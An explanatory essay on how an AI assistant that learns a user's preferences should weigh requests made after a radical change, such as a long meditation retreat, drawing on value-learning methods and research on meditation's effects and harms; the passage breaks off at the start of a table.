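# Should value learners defer to reports from radically altered mental states?

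## What would it mean for an AI to defer to someone whose mind has changed?

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their words and behavior and acts on the result. Assistants built on large language models increasingly fit this description because they keep notes on a user for months, work out what that user likes, and book, buy and write things accordingly. Deference means letting a person's report override other evidence about what is good, either for that person or in general. An assistant usually has little reason to hesitate to defer. For example, if a user says her new chair hurts her back, her report is better evidence of that than any review of the chair.

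The case is harder when the person has changed a great deal since the assistant got to know her. Drugs, illness, grief, religious conversion and intensive meditation can all cause such changes. Some long-term meditators say that pain no longer troubles them in the way it used to, that they no longer find a self at the centre of experience, or that ambitions they once lived by now motivate them less. Some of them call this wisdom, but intensive meditation harms others.

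In a hypothetical case, Lena has spent six years running a project that builds free software for rural clinics. She has asked her AI assistant to protect the project by keeping her mornings clear, turning down offers that would pull her away, and holding her to the work when she gets discouraged. Then she spends three months on a silent meditation retreat. When she comes home, she tells the assistant to drop the project, give away her savings and find her a place where she can meditate full time. She is calm, and she says she has never seen things so clearly.

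### From words and choices to an estimate

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) fits many methods of value learning into one framework. The machine treats whatever a person does as a choice from a set of options, works out what each option would mean for its own behaviour, and infers which reward function would make that choice sensible. (A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is by the person's values.) When someone compares two plans, the options are explicit. When someone switches a robot off, the other option was to let it carry on, so the robot should infer that whatever it was about to do scored badly. A spoken instruction also counts as a choice, once the machine has matched it to the courses of action that would satisfy it.

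People slip, so the model allows for bad choices. The probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r is the reward function and the sum runs over all the options. The number β stands for how reliably the person picks what is best by her own lights. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost never errs. The learner starts with some spread of belief over possible reward functions and updates it, by Bayes' rule, with each thing she says or does.

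Suppose Lena's assistant considers only two hypotheses. In the first, the project is worth 1 to her and full-time practice is worth 0; in the second, the values are swapped. The assistant starts at even odds and sets β at 2, so each statement from her multiplies the odds of the hypothesis it favors by about 7.4. Five requests before the retreat to protect the project raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 99.995%. One request afterwards to drop it lowers that probability to 99.97%. Lena would have to repeat that request four more times to return the assistant to even odds.

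That arithmetic is right if all the statements are evidence about a single, unchanging reward function, as most methods assume. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, connect these methods to rational choice theory, the tradition in economics that infers people's preferences from their choices. They grant that fixed preferences are a reasonable assumption for a system that deals with someone briefly, on a matter that can be separated from the rest of life. The assumption is also convenient, because old evidence improves an estimate only if the thing being estimated hasn't changed. Personalisation does not solve the problem because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, an assistant that takes a user's currently inferred preferences as its target also treats them as fixed.

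Even over two weeks, the assumption is only roughly true. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) had more than 400 people choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to settle on a simpler rule, while others seemed to waver at random, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. The researchers say that whether an AI should align with the earlier answer, the later one or neither depends on why the answer changed.

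A learner could also explain Lena's new request by lowering β, that is, by supposing that she has become a worse judge of her own good. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Armstrong and Mindermann's formal result that nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour without some prior assumption about what is reasonable. The same transcript can therefore fit either a change in Lena's preferences or a decline in her judgment.

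Everyday assistants mostly use cruder methods than Bayesian updating. *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest common set-up, in which the system stores short text notes about the user and pastes them all into each new session. Designs differ in how they handle conflicting notes. One test in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) gives credit for using the newest entry when a recorded fact has changed. That is plainly right for a new address, but much less clearly so for a new view of what life is for. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) object that overwriting a note erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has merely withdrawn. Their system keeps the supporting evidence with each claim, along with the situations where it applies and whether it is active, superseded or retracted. This gives a better record, but later statements still supersede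 earlier ones.

Old notes can also stay in use by accident. Lena might ask about monasteries without ever saying that she has given up the project. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios of this sort, such as a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested got 55.2% of the questions right. Models often found the newer remark but failed to act on it.

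### Preferences, values and wishes about wishes

Saying that Lena's preference has changed leaves out why it changed. For Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a preference only ranks one option above another, and the reasons for the ranking come from values, the concepts people use to judge things, such as health, honesty or beauty. Lena now prefers practice to the project. She may still care about relieving suffering, as she did when she started writing software for clinics, but now think that meditation does more to relieve it. Or she may no longer care whether clinics have software. In the first case, the assistant could usefully show her what the project has achieved. In the second, that wouldn't address her reason for preferring practice. An assistant that has stored only her preference can't tell which case applies.

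People also have wishes about their own wishes, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Someone can have a prejudice and want to be rid of it. People also care about how their preferences come about, and may object to a subliminal advertisement even if they like the product. Lena expressed a meta-preference when she told the assistant to hold her to the work if she lost heart. She acted on another when she decided to go on retreat, if she went hoping to care less about success. Those two wishes conflict, and the earlier Lena held both, so it is too simple to say that the earlier Lena wanted the project and the later one doesn't. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

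*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve as means, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Hunger alone can change how patient people are and how they judge risks. Changes to the deeper layers usually take longer, as when people reorder their priorities as they age. If meditators' accounts are right, a retreat can change identity and values within weeks, which makes the result harder to interpret.

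One way to repair the fixed-target method is to assume that people are slowly finding out what they wanted all along. The assistant should then aim for what Lena would prefer if she were better informed. This works if the retreat taught her that she had never enjoyed running the project. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it does not work for drift, deliberate change or transformation, where the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Much of the dispute about meditation is over whether it reveals what people already wanted or changes what they want. Buddhist traditions present insight as seeing how things are, which would make Lena's change a discovery. A sceptic would say that her tastes have shifted. It could be both, since some experiences teach a person something and change what she values at the same time.

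### What happens on a retreat

In concentration practice, the meditator holds attention on one object, often the breath at the nostrils, and returns to it whenever the mind wanders. Buddhists call this *samatha*, and psychologists call it "focused attention". With skill, it can lead to jhana, one of a series of stable, absorbed and often blissful states. A meditator in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* says that by the second jhana the absorption sustains itself without effort. In insight practice, or *vipassana*, the meditator watches thoughts, sensations and feelings come and go without reacting to them. *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief* equates this with what psychologists call open monitoring. In *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, Ehmann, Sezer and colleagues (2025) list end points of advanced practice, including cessation, an event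 after which the meditator reports that experience stopped altogether.

Most research on meditation concerns single sessions, training of a few days, or courses of six to eight weeks, but retreats involve far more practice. Conklin, Zanesco and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in peripheral oxytocin and vasopressin*, studied month-long insight retreats in California. Participants practised for about ten hours a day, alternating between sitting and walking, and did an hour of chores. They neither spoke nor made eye contact except in meetings with teachers. The centre required them to have done at least two earlier retreats of a week or more. *Shifting Baselines* describes two residential retreats that lasted three months each. At ten hours a day, three months comes to about 900 hours. Ehmann and colleagues set their threshold for a long-term meditator at 1,500 hours, or roughly an hour a day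 for five years.

Lena's new wishes are also plausible. *The varieties of contemplative experience*, a study of meditation-related difficulties among Western Buddhists, records changes in motivation that often accompanied a changed view of the world. The practitioners described two of these changes as impairing: losing the desire for activities they used to enjoy and losing the drive to pursue goals. Because the study focused on difficulties, it can't be used to estimate how many meditators would report the same changes.

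### What Lena is reporting, and about what

Reports made during an altered state usually convey little. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 meditators as they moved through eight successive jhanas, pressing a button at each transition. One meditator skipped two presses because they would have disrupted the practice. The researchers worry that pressing the button may have disturbed the absorption they were trying to measure.

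After each full run, the same meditators rated the stability of their attention, their bliss and other qualities from 1 to 10. A report made after a state can convey far more than one made during it, but it depends on memory. A meditator can report a cessation only afterwards, because by their own account they experienced nothing during it.

A value that Lena holds after a lasting change is a different case. If she still wants to leave the project a year from now, on an ordinary working day, that wish reflects who she has become, even if she has forgotten what the retreat felt like. Ehmann and colleagues distinguish, as psychologists do, between states, which are brief and depend mostly on circumstances, and traits, which last and have internal causes. They treat the idea that states can become traits as a hypothesis. The people in Conklin and colleagues' study filled in their second set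 of questionnaires three weeks into the retreat, while they were still living in silence, so a changed score could reflect the setting as easily as the person. On the day Lena comes home, nobody, including Lena, can know whether her wishes will last.

What a report is about matters as much as when it is made. Suppose someone whose mind has changed says, "I have seen that none of it matters." She could be describing an experience in which she stopped striving for some weeks and felt relieved. She could be saying how she should live from now on. Or she could mean that ambition is a mistake for anyone.

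An assistant might take her word on what the experience felt like, but not on what is good for her or what matters for everyone. Only she felt the relief, and the assistant can accept that it was profound without accepting that relief is all a life should contain. Her life and money are hers whether or not she is right about what is good for her. An assistant could pay out the savings for that reason and remain quite unsure that this is good for her, in which case it would be complying with her request without deferring to her judgment. She has no such claim over what matters for everyone, where her testimony is one person's among many. A system that deferred to her on that question would start treating other users differently, for example by congratulating a stranger a little less warmly on a promotion.

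### Two ways to fail her

The assistant could go on keeping her mornings clear and turning down invitations to practise, and so serve goals she has outgrown. It would then be using her old instructions to obstruct her, though this might look like loyalty because she did ask it to hold her to the work.

Or the assistant could transfer the savings in the week she returns. Three months later the clarity has faded, or has turned out to be the first sign of an illness, but the money is gone and her colleagues have taken other jobs. The assistant would have carried out the wishes of a passing or damaged state. Waiting to see whether a wish persists guards against acting on a passing state, but not necessarily a damaged one, because damage can last.

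A learner that pools all its evidence is prone to the first error, and one that relies on the newest note is prone to the second. Without better evidence about what has happened to Lena, any adjustment that makes one error rarer makes the other more common. The right balance also depends on what she is requesting. If wrongly giving away the savings would be nine times as bad as wrongly holding them back, the assistant should go ahead only when it is more than 90% sure that the wish is lasting and sound. It needs almost no assurance of this to look up places to practise. Delay also does harm, because the project goes on spending money in her name and a place at a monastery may go to someone else.

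Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the assistant aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of at anyone's preferences. Such an assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants or which of two incomparable lives is better. It lets her values change through acceptable kinds of exploration and reflection, without manipulating her. That rules out both nagging Lena back to her desk and cheering her on. The proposal depends heavily on what counts as acceptable, and they concede that it is not obvious how to tell a legitimate change of values from an illegitimate one. A change is legitimate if the way it came about gives others no grounds to prevent or undo it.

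## What does deep meditation change in feeling, the sense of self and what people want?

Whether others should respect a change like Lena's depends partly on what has changed. The most basic possibility is a change in valence, which is how good or bad an experience feels. If a headache, an insult or a success feels better or worse to her than it did last year, some of her wishes will probably change too.

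### Bliss, equanimity and the absence of feeling

Valence changes most in the jhanas. Meditators describe joy and bliss in the first two, contentment in the third and equanimity in the fourth. Equanimity means meeting pleasant and unpleasant experiences without craving or resistance, where craving is the felt need for the present experience to be different. From the fifth jhana onward, the body and surroundings fade, and meditators speak of boundless space or nothingness. Pleasure therefore doesn't keep increasing through the sequence. *Dynamic brain states underlying advanced concentrative absorption meditation* (Treves, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional account, in which joy and effort drop away until only mental ease and single-pointed attention remain.

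Treves and colleagues scanned one 52-year-old teacher through 27 runs of jhana, and all the earlier brain imaging of these states had also used single cases. Yang and colleagues were the first to study a group. Their 20 meditators had practised for about 20,500 hours on average, though this varied widely. As control tasks, the same people silently recalled the past week or counted down from 10,000 in fives while in the scanner. The researchers used these tasks instead of the usual period of rest because experienced meditators may start meditating when told to rest. Even so, some participants noticed a little jhana during the control tasks.

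The main measure was regional homogeneity, or how closely activity at each point in the brain tracks activity at neighbouring points. Compared with counting and remembering, jhana lowered it in prefrontal and orbitofrontal areas and raised it towards the back of the brain. The researchers link those frontal areas to narrative thought and deliberate control. The early jhanas mostly showed the drop at the front, while the seventh and eighth showed large rises in visual and movement areas.

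In Yang and colleagues' study, people who rated their equanimity in the fourth jhana more highly had lower homogeneity in the right hippocampus, a region important for memory. Equanimity ratings had no such link with the study's other two kinds of brain measure. The hippocampus link is the most direct result, and it is narrower than the tight coupling between these brain measures and equanimity that the researchers describe.

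The researchers also infer that jhana reduces the processes behind suffering. They compared their brain maps with maps of many mental functions compiled from earlier studies, and found that jhana resembled attention and planning and was unlike fear, stress and anxiety. Inferring a mental state from brain activity is risky, because one region can serve many functions. Oddly, the jhana maps were also unlike the general maps for "emotion" and "valence", even in the first two jhanas, where the meditators reported bliss. The meditators' own ratings are better evidence of how the states felt. A control task that was pleasant but not meditative would have helped to separate bliss from concentration.

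Extended cessation is even harder to place on a scale from bad to good, since people who enter it report afterwards that they felt nothing. Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men, aged 32, 46 and 66, who can reportedly enter this state at will and come out at a chosen time. The men estimated their lifetime practice at 9,000 to 35,000 hours or more. In each of three runs, a man set out to stay in the state for about 15 minutes, pressed a button before entering, and pressed it again when he came out. Nobody can signal the moment experience stops, so the researchers discarded the first and last minute between the two presses. They used the same counting and remembering tasks as the jhana study.

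Homogeneity fell in the insula, which helps turn signals from the body into feelings, and in part of the ventral tegmental area, which helps mark things as worth pursuing. It also fell in the hippocampus and the orbitofrontal cortex. It rose in visual areas, even though the men say they experienced nothing in this state. The researchers suggest that the sensory areas kept working while the systems that normally turn their activity into experience disengaged, but they call this speculative. They also warn that homogeneity measures local coordination, not how strongly a region is firing.

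All three men described clarity and a strong, lasting peace after cessation, and said they tended to want solitude. That wish is at least a temporary change in motivation. But in the questionnaire the men described how they typically experience the state, and two of them answered it only after data collection had ended, so their answers don't show how long the peace or the wish for solitude lasted after these scans.

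Most cessations are much shorter. In *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events*, van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain's electrical activity around 37 cessations, each lasting a few seconds, in one experienced teacher who co-wrote the paper. The correlation between the signal at one moment and the signal much later rose in the last 11 seconds before a cessation and stayed high until about 24 seconds after it. Practitioners sometimes come out of a cessation feeling that something fundamental in them has reset, but the analysis stopped at 40 seconds, too soon to tell whether anything had reset permanently.

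Studies this small can show that a state is possible. When one person enters it repeatedly and the brain changes in a similar way each time, chance is a poor explanation. But such studies can't show how many meditators would reach it. Even if a researcher picked three practitioners at random and all three reported lasting peace, the true share of practitioners who would report it could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. These researchers instead chose experts who could already enter the states, so the samples leave out anyone who practised for thousands of hours without success, or who gave up because practice made them ill. Nobody scanned the experts before they learned to meditate, and some may have been unusually calm to begin with.

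Averages over a few people can also mislead. The oldest of the three men in the cessation study, who used his own method to enter cessation, showed the reverse of the group's pattern in parts of the brain. In the jhana study, the overall power of brain activity mostly fell, but an earlier case study from the same laboratory found that it rose in one meditator.

### Pain that bothers people less

Pain offers firmer evidence about valence, because researchers can apply a controlled amount of heat and ask people separately how intense the sensation is and how unpleasant it is, or roughly how much it bothers them.

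In a 2013 experiment by Antoine Lutz and colleagues, summarised in *Mechanism of Action of Mindfulness-Based Interventions for Pain Relief*, 14 long-term meditators and 14 novices each had a probe on the left wrist that heated up to 49°C. According to *The neural mechanisms of mindfulness-based pain relief*, the experts had more than 10,000 hours of practice in Tibetan traditions and the novices had a week of practice at home. The experts rated the heat as less unpleasant than the novices did, but no less intense. This difference in unpleasantness appeared when the experts meditated by staying open to whatever arose, including the pain. During focused attention, both groups gave lower intensity ratings, by similar amounts.

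Just before each heat stimulus, the experts showed less activity in brain regions associated with anxiety, and those with more lifetime practice showed the least in one of these regions. They also got used to repeated heat more quickly, according to Center for Healthy Minds' *Meditation Expertise Changes Experience of Pain*, a summary from the laboratory that ran the experiment. Some of the apparent change in pain may therefore come from dreading it less.

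Other experiments found the same split between the two ratings. *Differential effects on pain intensity and unpleasantness of two meditation practices* (2010) also compared long-term meditators with novices, and *Mind-body practices, interoception and pain* summarises a 2021 experiment with Buddhist practitioners. In the 2021 experiment, the best predictor of low unpleasantness among both practitioners and novices was "cognitive defusion", the ability to notice a thought as a thought without being caught up in it. People who catastrophised less about pain also found it less unpleasant. This suggests that the sensation of heat prompts a thought such as "I can't stand this", which adds to the distress. A trained meditator may still have the sensation but be less caught up in the thought.

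Recordings of brain activity partly support this account. In *Differential Effects of Meditation States on Neural Pain Processing*, Kolev, Malinowski and colleagues (2026) painfully stimulated a nerve in 19 meditators who had spent an average of 18 years in monasteries, and in 15 people with under 250 hours of practice. They compared rest with three kinds of meditation. Meditating did not alter the brain's early sensory response to the pain in either group. The differences came in later activity that reflects attention and appraisal. But an earlier analysis of the same data found that the experienced meditators damped the incoming signal even at rest.

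The intensity of pain doesn't always stay the same, either. *Mindfulness meditation is related to sensory-affective uncoupling of pain* (2020) describes the earlier results as mixed and attributes this to differences in the style of meditation and the skill of the people tested. In one experiment, Zen meditators needed more heat than other people before they reported the same level of pain. "Less unpleasant but equally intense" fairly describes what experts report during open monitoring, but it doesn't apply to all meditators all the time.

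All these studies compare people who chose to meditate with people who didn't. *Neural Signatures of Pain Modulation in Short-Term and Long-Term Mindfulness Training* describes a randomised trial that avoided this problem, though only for beginners. Volunteers took an eight-week mindfulness course or a health course of the same length with equally encouraging teachers, or stayed on a waiting list. On a scale from 0 to 20, the unpleasantness of pain fell by about 1.0 point after the mindfulness course and 1.2 points after the health course, so mindfulness had no advantage here. A supportive group and an expectation of benefit may have been enough to produce the drop. Mindfulness did have an advantage on a brain signature of pain, a pattern of activity that researchers had previously trained a computer to recognise.

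The same researchers tested 30 long-term meditators, who reported less pain than non-meditators but did not differ from them on either of two such signatures. The meditators may have changed how they judged or described pain much more than how they processed it, or the signatures may miss what meditation changes. Among these 30, people with more hours of intensive retreat scored lower on the signature that tracks how thoughts and expectations shape pain (a correlation of −0.65). Hours of daily practice at home showed no such link. That would fit Lena, whose change came on retreat, but people who find retreats rewarding also go on more of them, so the retreats may not have caused the lower scores.

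The trial's procedure makes intensity hard to compare between groups. The experimenters first found the temperature that each person rated 14 out of 20 and based that person's painful stimuli on it. Anyone who felt heat less strongly would have been given a hotter probe, which would hide part of the difference.

The review by Ehmann and colleagues found stronger evidence for gains in equanimity, including lower sensitivity to pain, than for most other effects of long-term practice. *Reimagining pain as an allostatic imperative* describes a study in which some of the brain differences between meditators and others appeared even when the meditators weren't meditating. If that finding holds up, at least part of the change is a trait, and someone like Lena could keep it after she comes home.

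### Reward

Equanimity, by definition, applies to pleasant experiences as well as unpleasant ones. If meditation makes pain less bothersome, it might also make rewards less compelling. That would matter for a value learner, which relies heavily on what people pursue.

Much of the brain research on reward concerns surprise. In a standard model, a person who expects a reward of size V and receives one of size r registers a prediction error

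δ = r − V

and then moves the expectation a little way towards what happened, by adding α · δ to V, where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. A better result than expected gives a positive error, and a disappointment gives a negative one. In 2015 Ulrich Kirk and Read Montague scanned experienced meditators and non-meditators during a task in which cues predicted rewards and people had only to receive them. In the putamen, a region involved in learning from reward, the meditators showed weaker responses to both kinds of error. Early in the task, though, both groups had responded strongly. The meditators' brains evidently registered the rewards, and the difference emerged with repetition.

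Kirk then worked with Kirk Warren Brown and Jonathan Downar on a study in which 34 meditators and 44 other people could win money by responding quickly. The meditators showed less activity in the caudate, another reward region, while waiting for a chance to win, and less in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when the money arrived. Yet the two groups did equally well at the task, so someone watching only their behaviour would have had no reason to think the meditators cared less about the money.

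Choices did differ in an earlier experiment by Kirk, Downar and Montague, which used the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The meditators accepted unfair offers more than half the time, and non-meditators about a quarter of the time. Ehmann and colleagues list more rational decision-making as a result of equanimity. Accepting is rational in the narrow sense that a little money is better than none, but a person who refuses may be giving up money to punish unfairness, and may think this worthwhile. The choices alone don't show whether the meditators felt the insult less or cared less about fairness.

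### Self and purpose in 60 meditators

Experiments with heat and money don't measure the change that matters most in Lena's case, her new sense of who she is and what her life is for. Laboratory studies of the self mostly cover what happens during meditation. *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, for instance, compared advanced meditators, novices and non-meditators while they watched their breath. The advanced group reported the deepest meditation, and depth rose with lifetime hours of practice. *The varieties of contemplative experience* is the richest source on changes that continue outside meditation.

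For that study, researchers interviewed Western Buddhists between 2010 and 2016, for roughly 45 minutes to two hours each. They analyzed 60 of the interviews, 20 from each of the Theravada, Zen and Tibetan traditions. Most of the 60 interviewees taught meditation, and 43% had more than 10,000 hours of practice.

The researchers looked for difficult cases through experienced teachers, who referred students who had had notable or challenging experiences. Many of those students suggested friends. The researchers then excluded four people who turned out to have had no such difficulties. The percentages therefore describe people selected for having had difficulties, not meditators in general.

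| Change | Share of the 60 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation or goals | 78% | Any shift in what the person pursued |
| Boundary between self and others or the world | 53% | Merging with the surroundings, or expanding beyond the body |
| Worldview | 48% | New ideas about the self or reality, or confusion about them |
| Effort or striving | 42% | Practice becoming effortless, or more strained |
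| Sense of agency | 25% | No feeling of being the one who acts |
| Basic sense of self | 25% | A feeling of no longer existing, or of being about to disappear |
| Life story | 22% | A different view of oneself over time |
| Pleasure or drive | 18% | No desire for activities once enjoyed, or no motivation to pursue goals |

Only fear and related feelings, at 82%, came up more often than a change in motivation or goals. The interviewers asked open questions rather than using a checklist, so people may have had changes they didn't mention. The figures partly reflect what stood out in people's memories.

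The 78% is also less informative than it looks because it covers any change of motivation, not just apathy. It would include both someone who left a career to enter a monastery and someone who gave up on becoming a monk. About 47 people reported changed goals, and about 11 reported lost pleasure or drive. Even if all 11 were among the 47, at least 36 or so changed their goals without reporting that loss. Lena's assistant therefore has a reason not to treat a dropped project as a symptom in itself.

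Changes in the sense of self also felt different to different people. When the boundary between themselves and the world dissolved, some felt curious, some blissful and some terrified. People who lost the sense of agency said that actions such as crying, walking or even speaking happened without anyone doing them. A value learner's model requires that a person's behaviour depend on what she values, but not that she feel she is the one acting. She may say that nobody is deciding anything and still choose tea over coffee every morning.

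Many of the difficulties were serious and long-lasting. Symptoms lasted a median of one to three years, ranging from a few days to more than ten years. Seventy-three per cent had moderate to severe impairment in at least one area of life, where "moderate" meant temporarily losing a quarter to a half of normal functioning or needing outpatient treatment. Seventeen per cent needed inpatient care, and 17% reported suicidality. If Lena's new wishes came from a disturbance like these, they could easily last a year and look settled.

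Meditation probably contributed to many of these experiences. The researchers used criteria that drug regulators apply to judge whether a treatment caused a side effect when no suitable trial exists. Of the 60, 85% had the experience during or soon after practice, about 60% found that it eased when they meditated less, and 61% found that it came back when they resumed. The interviews can't rule out other causes in each case, but coincidence is unlikely to explain them all. The trouble also arose outside retreats and in people with no history of mental illness. It began on or just after a retreat for 72%, but a quarter of the group had been meditating for less than an hour a day, and about a third had a psychiatric history.

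The participants and their teachers also disagreed about what the changes meant. One tradition might see an experience as progress while another saw it as a problem, and a family or a doctor might see it differently from both. How people interpreted the experience, and how others responded, affected how much distress followed. Lena's account of her retreat will therefore combine a description of what happened to her with an interpretation she partly learned from her teachers.

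### Short sessions, work and helping

Random assignment can show what meditators would have wanted had they never meditated, which interviews can't. Researchers have used it to study motivation, but the sessions lasted only minutes.

In *Mindfulness Meditation Impairs Task Motivation but Not Performance* (2018), Andrew Hafenbrack and Kathleen Vohs had some people follow a short guided meditation and others do something else. The meditators then felt less motivated to take on a task, usually a mundane one, apparently because they were less focused on the future and less physically alert. They still did the task about as well as everyone else. The researchers suggest that meditation also freed people from distracting worries, so that better concentration made up for weaker motivation.

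This result is only weak evidence for the popular worry that meditation reduces ambition. A relaxed person may not feel like editing a memo for the next half hour but still care as much as ever about her career, and the effect could wear off within hours. But these experiments can't rule out that spending ten hours a day in a similar state on a retreat has effects that a short recording doesn't.

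A brief mindfulness exercise can make people help others more or less, depending on how they see themselves. In *Minding Your Own Business?*, published in 2021, Michael Poulin and colleagues gave people either a mindfulness exercise or a control exercise, then a chance to help a charity. In the first study, of 366 people, those who thought of themselves mainly as independent individuals helped less after the mindfulness exercise, while those who thought of themselves mainly in terms of their relationships helped more. The same split appeared in a second study of 325 people, in which the researchers prompted participants to think in one way or the other. Mindfulness seems to have strengthened a tendency that was already active.

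If something similar happens on long retreats, the values people bring and those the community encourages could matter as much as the technique. Two people could do the same practice for three months and come home wanting opposite things. Nobody has shown this, and a brief exercise is very different from about 900 hours of meditation.

In later experiments, Hafenbrack and colleagues asked people to think about occasions when they had wronged someone. Those who then meditated on their breath felt less guilty, which made them less willing to make amends. People were more willing to make amends after loving-kindness meditation, in which they deliberately cultivated warmth towards others, than after breath meditation. A meditator may be glad to feel less guilt, even though the person they wronged may lose out as a result.

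### Changed feelings and changed preferences

The guilt experiments show why it helps to distinguish feelings from preferences. A person who makes amends only to stop feeling guilty has less reason to do so once the guilt has gone, but someone who thinks she owes amends can still make them when she feels calm. Meditation might change how guilty someone feels without changing what she thinks she owes, or it might change both.

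Researchers have measured the change in feeling much better than the change in preferences. For pain, they can repeat a controlled stimulus, collect separate ratings of intensity and unpleasantness, and compare the ratings with brain activity. For life goals, the main evidence in long-term practitioners comes from interviews in which people who were selected because they had difficulties recalled their experiences. Most of the randomised experiments tested a preference only once, shortly after a brief session. To know whether a retreat changes what people value, researchers would need to offer participants the same serious choices before the retreat and long after it, and do the same with similar people who wanted to go but had to wait.

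Choices alone wouldn't be enough, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the most someone would pay to avoid a burst of heat is

payment = w × u

where u is how unpleasant she finds the heat, on a scale from 0 to 20, and w is how much money she would give up to be spared one point of unpleasantness. Before a retreat she rates the heat at 10 and would pay £10, so w is £1. Afterwards she would pay only £5. Perhaps the heat now bothers her half as much, and u has fallen to 5 while w is still £1. Or it feels just as bad and she minds feeling bad half as much, so that w has fallen to 50p. A learner that sees only the payments can't distinguish the two. If it also asks for her rating, and she still uses the scale in the same way, it can.

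The difference would show up elsewhere in her life. In the first case, the assistant should revise only its estimate of how much heat bothers her, since a lonely evening or a humiliating meeting may trouble her as much as ever. In the second, it should expect her to accept all sorts of discomfort for smaller rewards than before.

A change in feeling doesn't determine how a person's plans will change, either. If criticism no longer hurts, Lena might find the project easier to run and take on more of it. Or she might discover that she had mainly been working to avoid feeling like a failure, and stop. Her assistant could ask how an ordinary working day now feels, but it would also need to ask whether she still wants rural clinics to have the software, even if someone else builds it.

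## How often does meditation harm people, and what do they then believe and want?

Lena's answers would carry less weight if the retreat had made her ill. Her assistant would need to estimate how likely that is, but published rates of harm from meditation range from about 1% to nearly 80%, mainly because researchers have counted different things, from being unable to function normally for a month to being bothered by little things for a while.

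In *Prevalence and Predictors of Self-Reported Adverse Experiences in Digital Meditation Training*, Beloborodova, Smith and colleagues (2026) distinguish adverse experiences from adverse effects. An adverse experience is distress that occurs around meditation, and an adverse effect is distress that meditation causes. Surveys often treat the two as the same. Someone who meditates every day during a divorce will probably have adverse experiences even if the meditation is doing no harm.

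### Why the rates differ

The wording of the question can more than double the reported rate of problems. In *Incidence and Predictors of Meditation-Related Unusual Experiences and Adverse Effects*, Van Dam, Targett and colleagues (2025) asked 886 American meditators about problems in several ways. On a single general question, 31.4% reported a challenging, difficult or distressing experience. The figure was 58.4% on one checklist of specific problems and 78.3% on another. Only 9.1% said adverse effects had impaired their functioning. A checklist reminds people of things they had forgotten, but it also picks up things that did them no harm. In one of Beloborodova and colleagues' studies, people who ticked "increased sensitivity to sound" rated it, on average, as a positive experience.

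Goldberg, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of meditation-related adverse effects in a population-based sample*, got similar results from 434 Americans who had meditated at some point in their lives. Of these, 32.3% reported adverse effects when asked a general question and 50.0% did when given a checklist, while 10.6% reported some impairment. So in both surveys, about one in ten people who had tried meditation thought it had interfered with their lives. The impairment lasted a month or more for 1.2% of Goldberg and colleagues' sample, which is only about five people.

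Surveys of regular meditators find lower rates, even though these people have usually practised more. In *Unpleasant meditation-related experiences in regular meditators*, about a quarter of more than 1,000 people had had a "particularly unpleasant" experience. *Prevalence, predictors and types of unpleasant and adverse effects of meditation* (Pauly, Bergmann and colleagues, 2021) found the same for 22% of 1,370 people. In *Unwanted effects* (Cebolla, Demarzo and colleagues, 2017), 25.4% of 342 meditators reported unwanted effects, most of which passed without medical help. The rates may be lower because "particularly unpleasant" is a stricter criterion than "challenging", and because these surveys miss people who gave up meditation after it hurt them.

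An unpleasant experience needn't be harmful, either. Baer, Crane and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency of Self-reported Unpleasant Events and Harm in a Mindfulness-Based Program*, followed 84 schoolteachers and 74 university students through an eight-week course, and about two-thirds of them reported unpleasant experiences with the practice. According to Beloborodova and colleagues, 85% to 92% of those affected were at most somewhat upset. But trials that wait for participants to volunteer their problems undercount them. Jönhagen, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Mindfulness Teacher Trainees' Experiences (MTTE)*, cite an estimate that this method can understate the true frequency more than twentyfold.

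Intensity of practice seems to matter too. In Van Dam and colleagues' survey, people who had been on retreats reported more adverse effects, even after the researchers controlled for psychological distress and unusual beliefs. *Meditation-related psychological adverse effects, challenging, unpleasant, and negative experiences* also links intensive or advanced practice to more problems. Matthew Sacchet, whose group used survey data from more than 3,000 people to study altered states linked to meditation, spoke of "an epidemic of subsequent suffering" in Harvard Gazette's *Meditation provides calming solace — except when it doesn't* (2025). But people who seek out retreats and altered states may differ from others in ways that questionnaires miss, and some of them would have suffered anyway.

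Surveys like these also depend on people's memories, sometimes of events many years earlier. Ofori Ward, Bailey and colleagues plan to follow 600 beginners for a year and ask them about problems every month (*The Effectiveness and Exploratory Cost-Effectiveness of Regular Meditation*, 2026). They expect to publish the results in January 2028.

### The Healthy Minds trials

Beloborodova and colleagues tried to find out how much of the distress meditation causes. They used data from two trials of the Healthy Minds Program, an app that combines guided meditations with short lessons on well-being. All participants were already anxious or depressed and had little or no experience of meditation. One trial followed American undergraduates for two weeks in 2021, and the other, adults from all 50 states for four weeks in 2024.

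| | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
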